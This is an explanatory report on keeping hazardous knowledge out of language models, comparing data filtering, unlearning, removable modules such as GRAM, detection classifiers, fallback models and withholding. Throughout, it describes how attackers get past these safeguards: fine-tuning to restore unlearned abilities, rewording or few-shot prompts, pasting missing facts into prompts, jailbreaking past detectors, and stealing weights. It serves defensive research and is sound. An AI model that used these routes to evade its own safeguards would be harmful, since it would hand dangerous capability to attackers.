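The filter in that study was a small classifier trained from a constitution, much like the ones Anthropic uses to screen conversations. Filtering therefore also depends on a detector, and its mistakes are harder to undo than those of a conversation classifier. Every user loses harmless knowledge when the filter removes it by mistake, and the model learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

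A classifier's test score can also be a poor guide to how well it will filter training data. Chen and colleagues got their best score on synthetic documents (an F1 of 0.96) by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier. When they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

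Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and the model never learned to predict the original token.

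The largest of these models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology, which borders on medicine, but not measurably worse at more distant subjects.

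### Unlearning after training

Unlike filtering training data, unlearning can be used on a model that already exists, and it costs far less than training a new one. RMU, a widely tested unlearning method, trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text move towards a random vector while its activations on other text stay roughly the same.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or just makes it hard to reach. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, most of the answers must still have been in the weights.

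Attackers may be able to restore an unlearned capability without training data on the dangerous subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance. Rewording the questions, or putting five example questions in the prompt, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

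Newer methods slow this recovery. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. The copy takes much longer to relearn the material, presumably because it picks up the first model's behaviour without its hidden knowledge, but the method requires training another model. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery on hazardous-knowledge tests after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, with a small loss of other knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that did very well at forgetting made-up facts, but its results still worsened after a single training pass over the forgotten material.

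Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a lot between studies. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each of their 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to match an unfiltered one. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the one treated with RMU, an unlearning method, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a tenfold advantage. The two studies used different subjects, attacks and unlearning methods, so the tenfold advantage may not hold in a new setting.

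### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues looked for a way to remove knowledge even when the filter misses some of the dangerous text. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. In their main experiment, a model with 254 million parameters learned from Wikipedia, and the subject to remove was biology. Training worked differently for three kinds of text:

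- Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved part.
- Some of the other text trained the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learned to work alone.
- The remaining text, which might include some unrecognised biology, updated everything.

After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed much of the model's biology.

The method tolerates missed documents because the reserved part soon becomes the best part of the model at predicting biology. An unlabelled biology article then changes mostly that part, even though nothing forces the change to happen there. The team measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 such tokens,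 about 0.7% as many. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology, the same number as for a strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU took only 50. The Wikipedia model needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same level on other subjects, which was the main drawback of its training method.

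Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. If *h* is the input to the layer, the output is

core(*h*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*h*) + … + *m_n* · module_*n*(*h*)

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. The team trained a model with 800 million parameters and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject.

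Roland and colleagues measure the remaining ability with a compute ratio. If an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a restricted model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did after 60,000, the restricted model's ratio is 0.60. General skill with language also helps a model predict virology text, so this ratio doesn't mean that the restricted model has 60% of the ordinary model's virology knowledge.

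When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is probably the most useful result for a real developer, who could never label everything correctly. But it is less certain than it looks, because the missing labels seem to have been random, while a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

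Roland and colleagues found that the method worked at every size they tried, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subject, the gap between the method's models and ordinary models of the same size grew with scale. But they point out that the larger models still performed better on that subject than the smaller ones. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

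### The case for detection

Anthropic relies mainly on detection for its hosted models. One practical advantage of this approach is that legitimate dual-use work can continue. A detector can allow a request to repair a flaw and block a request to exploit it, although both draw on the same knowledge. A model without that knowledge can't help with either.

Detection is also easier to correct. Anthropic can update a classifier in days or weeks, whereas a developer that had filtered too much biology out of its training data would have to retrain the model from scratch or try to add the missing material afterwards. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding it later may work less well than including it from the start.

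Classifiers also help when a developer wants to launch quickly, because the developer can start with a broad one and refine it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. With filtering, the developer has to decide what to exclude before training, when it can't yet test what the finished model can do.

Finally, vetted users can have the full model, as they do with Mythos 5, whereas filtering would require a second model for them. But removal doesn't always require a second model. A developer using GRAM could leave the virology module on for an approved laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

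### Does a model have to know harm to recognise it?

Another argument for detection is that removal would leave a model unable to recognise the requests it should refuse. The best direct test of this among the filtering studies is Rathi and Radford's, which trained probes on filtered models to tell medical text from other text. These probes did only slightly worse than probes on unfiltered models, and the difference was smaller in larger models.

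The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse notably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can tell text like its training data from unfamiliar text. This is enough to refuse a whole subject, but it wasn't enough to tell neurology from infectious disease, which probes on the filtered models struggled to do. A model filtered in the same way might recognise that a request is about virology but be much worse at telling vaccine research from weapons research. Misuse detectors have to make that kind of distinction to avoid blocking harmless users.

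Some earlier studies seemed to support the argument more strongly, finding that models trained on less toxic text could be worse at recognising toxicity and easier to push into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity differs from detailed scientific knowledge because it is a tendency, which a model can show without any special information. Detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep them out.

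The model that answers the user doesn't have to be the one that recognises harm. Anthropic already runs separate classifiers next to its main models. Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise weapons information to keep that information out of another model. A developer could do both, by keeping dangerous information out of the main model and putting the knowledge needed for detection in a small classifier that only returns a score.

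The separation has some drawbacks. A probe uses the main model's activations, so filtering could remove the finer distinctions it depends on. Self-review would probably get worse too because, as Bayoumi and colleagues note, a model that checks its own output can catch only what it recognises as harmful. The separate classifier would also need enough expertise to work without the main model's help, which makes it more expensive to build and run.

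Some part of the safeguards needs knowledge of harm to detect misuse, but this doesn't show that the knowledge has to stay in the model that the public uses.

### The case for removal

The main argument for removal is that a detector is separate software, so people who run the model themselves can leave it out. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in an accompanying post of the same title that suppressing knowledge is plausible only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. Refusal training changes the weights, so it comes with the model, but fine-tuning can undo it.

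Removing the dangerous capability would also limit the damage when detectors miss misuse. Anyone who gets past all of Fable 5's detectors has the abilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, which Anthropic thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same jailbreak would get a vague or wrong answer from a model that had never learned the subject.

Rathi and Radford describe jailbreaks and defences as a cat-and-mouse game, and argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. They therefore want developers to shape what models learn in the first place. Roland and colleagues also expect restricting capabilities to give stronger assurance against jailbreaks than classifiers.

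O'Brien and colleagues add that tampering tests can provide evidence about hosted models. Red-teamers who fail to find a jailbreak may not have tried the right one. But if a model still can't answer after extensive fine-tuning on the subject, it probably lacks the ability, and no prompt is likely to elicit it.

Some developers already filter harmful content out of their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model describes doing this, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this too but are "incredibly secretive" about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection filtering adds to most commercial models.

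### How an attacker could get around removal

#### Supplying the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complemented filtering, but every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

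This is a serious weakness, though it doesn't make filtering useless. An attacker who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it. The risk is greater when the model can combine many papers into a plan that the attacker couldn't have made alone.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a hosted model can make misuse easier to detect, because an attacker may have to supply the missing facts in the prompt. One reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, is that a developer can monitor users' prompts and flag such material before the model gives dangerous instructions. An attacker who could ask an unfiltered model a short question in innocent terms may have to paste pages of virology into a filtered one, and those pages are much easier for an input classifier to recognise.

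O'Brien and colleagues see a legitimate use for the same weakness. A provider could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users.

#### Rebuilding knowledge from general skill

A sufficiently capable model might work out what a filter removed from its training data. Models in Fable 5's class, for example, could predict changes to a virus's outer shell without being trained for that task. A filter for documents about weapons might not prevent this.

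The filtering experiments can't show how much of the filtered knowledge a strong model could recover by reasoning. Their largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured whether a model could recall facts or predict text, not whether it could reason its way to a new result over many hours, as the strongest models of 2026 can. Filtering should still make the attacker's work slower and more expensive, because deriving a fact takes more effort than remembering it. How much more depends on the subject, since a strong model may be able to work out a standard calculation, but nobody can deduce the result of an unpublished experiment from first principles.

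#### Separating hacking from programming

Dangerous capabilities are hardest to remove in cybersecurity. To find a flaw in the file-sharing program, a model has to follow the code and notice where it does something its author didn't intend, and a programmer needs the same skill to fix an ordinary bug. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's importance for security to its strong coding and reasoning skills, which no developer of a coding assistant could filter out.

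GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, and the team measured how well the model predicted such papers with the module on and off. A model could get worse at this and still be able to find flaws in code, so the test doesn't show that turning the module off removes that ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method, as does Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

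Removal therefore looks most promising for specialised facts, such as how a particular pathogen behaves, and least promising for general skills. Detection is better suited to the general skills used in cybersecurity, because it can distinguish between two uses of the same skill when the request or the user's verified identity shows which one is intended.

### Withholding a model or falling back to a weaker one

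A developer that trusts neither its detectors nor its ability to remove a capability can decide not to release the model to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to large companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive security work under Project Glasswing, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

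Anthropic presented this as a temporary measure. In a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, it said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely in future. It said this would require better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams a head start was a reasonable trade-off.

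Fable 5 came out nine weeks later. According to its system card, the underlying model was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as developing exploits. Anthropic had moved from withholding this level of ability to offering it to the public behind detectors. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair software and Anthropic time to build classifiers, but it also kept everyone else from using a better model for unrelated work such as writing or data analysis.

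Fallback is less drastic than removal because it withholds the stronger model only from flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. For those requests, fallback has much the same effect as removal. But fallback depends entirely on the detector, because an attacker whose request isn't flagged still gets the stronger model.

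GRAM could provide a better fallback. If it worked on a model of this size, a developer could send a flagged virology request to the same model with the virology module switched off. A student whose harmless question was flagged would lose only the specialised knowledge and keep the stronger model's general ability to reason and write. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

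### Hosted, open-weight and stolen models

The value of each option depends on who controls the model. The table compares the options for a model the developer runs on its own servers, one it releases for download, and one that somebody steals.

| Option | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Blocks most harmful requests, but a miss exposes the full capability | Users can leave it out | The thief can leave it out |
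| Fallback | Limits flagged requests to a weaker model | Users can leave it out | The thief can leave it out |
| Filtering | Makes a jailbreak less useful, but users can supply facts | Resists a good deal of fine-tuning, for factual knowledge | As for open weights, but the thief may have more resources |
| Unlearning | Adds some protection, since attackers may be unable to fine-tune | A little fine-tuning can undo it | A little fine-tuning can undo it |
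| Removable modules | Allow different access for different users | The developer can delete modules before release | Help only if the thief doesn't get the modules |
| Withholding | Restricts use to approved organisations | Rules out a public release | Doesn't protect the weights |

Detection can replace removal for much dual-use work when the developer hosts the model, because it can then watch for misses, ban accounts and retrain its classifiers. In cybersecurity, there may be no good alternative to detection. Removal is worth more where a single miss could contribute to a catastrophe and few users need the knowledge, as with some details of biological weapons. Shilov and colleagues propose removal as one layer among several for this reason. Anthropic says that controlling what a model knows would be more robust than its current safeguards, though it still relies on them.

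For an open-weight model, detection can't replace removing the dangerous capability. A company that builds a product on the model can protect its users with a classifier, but an attacker will just download the original. The developer can't recall those copies to correct a mistake, so it has to decide before release whether to filter the training data, delete a module or withhold the model. O'Brien and colleagues favour combining filtering with methods such as circuit breaking, but they don't think safeguards inside the model are enough alone. They also want ways to monitor and reduce risks after release.

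None of these studies tested stolen weights directly, but the fine-tuning attacks are a reasonable guide because a thief could do the same things. A thief would probably be harder to stop than the attackers in those experiments, since someone able to steal a leading model may well have money, computing power and specialists, and could train on far more than 305 million tokens. Filtering would still force the thief to find the missing material and spend time training on it, whereas a model protected only by detectors would be fully useful at once.

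Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied the public model would also have the one reserved for vetted users. A developer using GRAM could keep the sensitive modules off most of its servers, so that a theft from an ordinary server would yield only the model without them. But the developer would still have to store the modules somewhere to serve vetted users, and a thief who reached them would have the full model. Protecting that copy depends on securing its weights.
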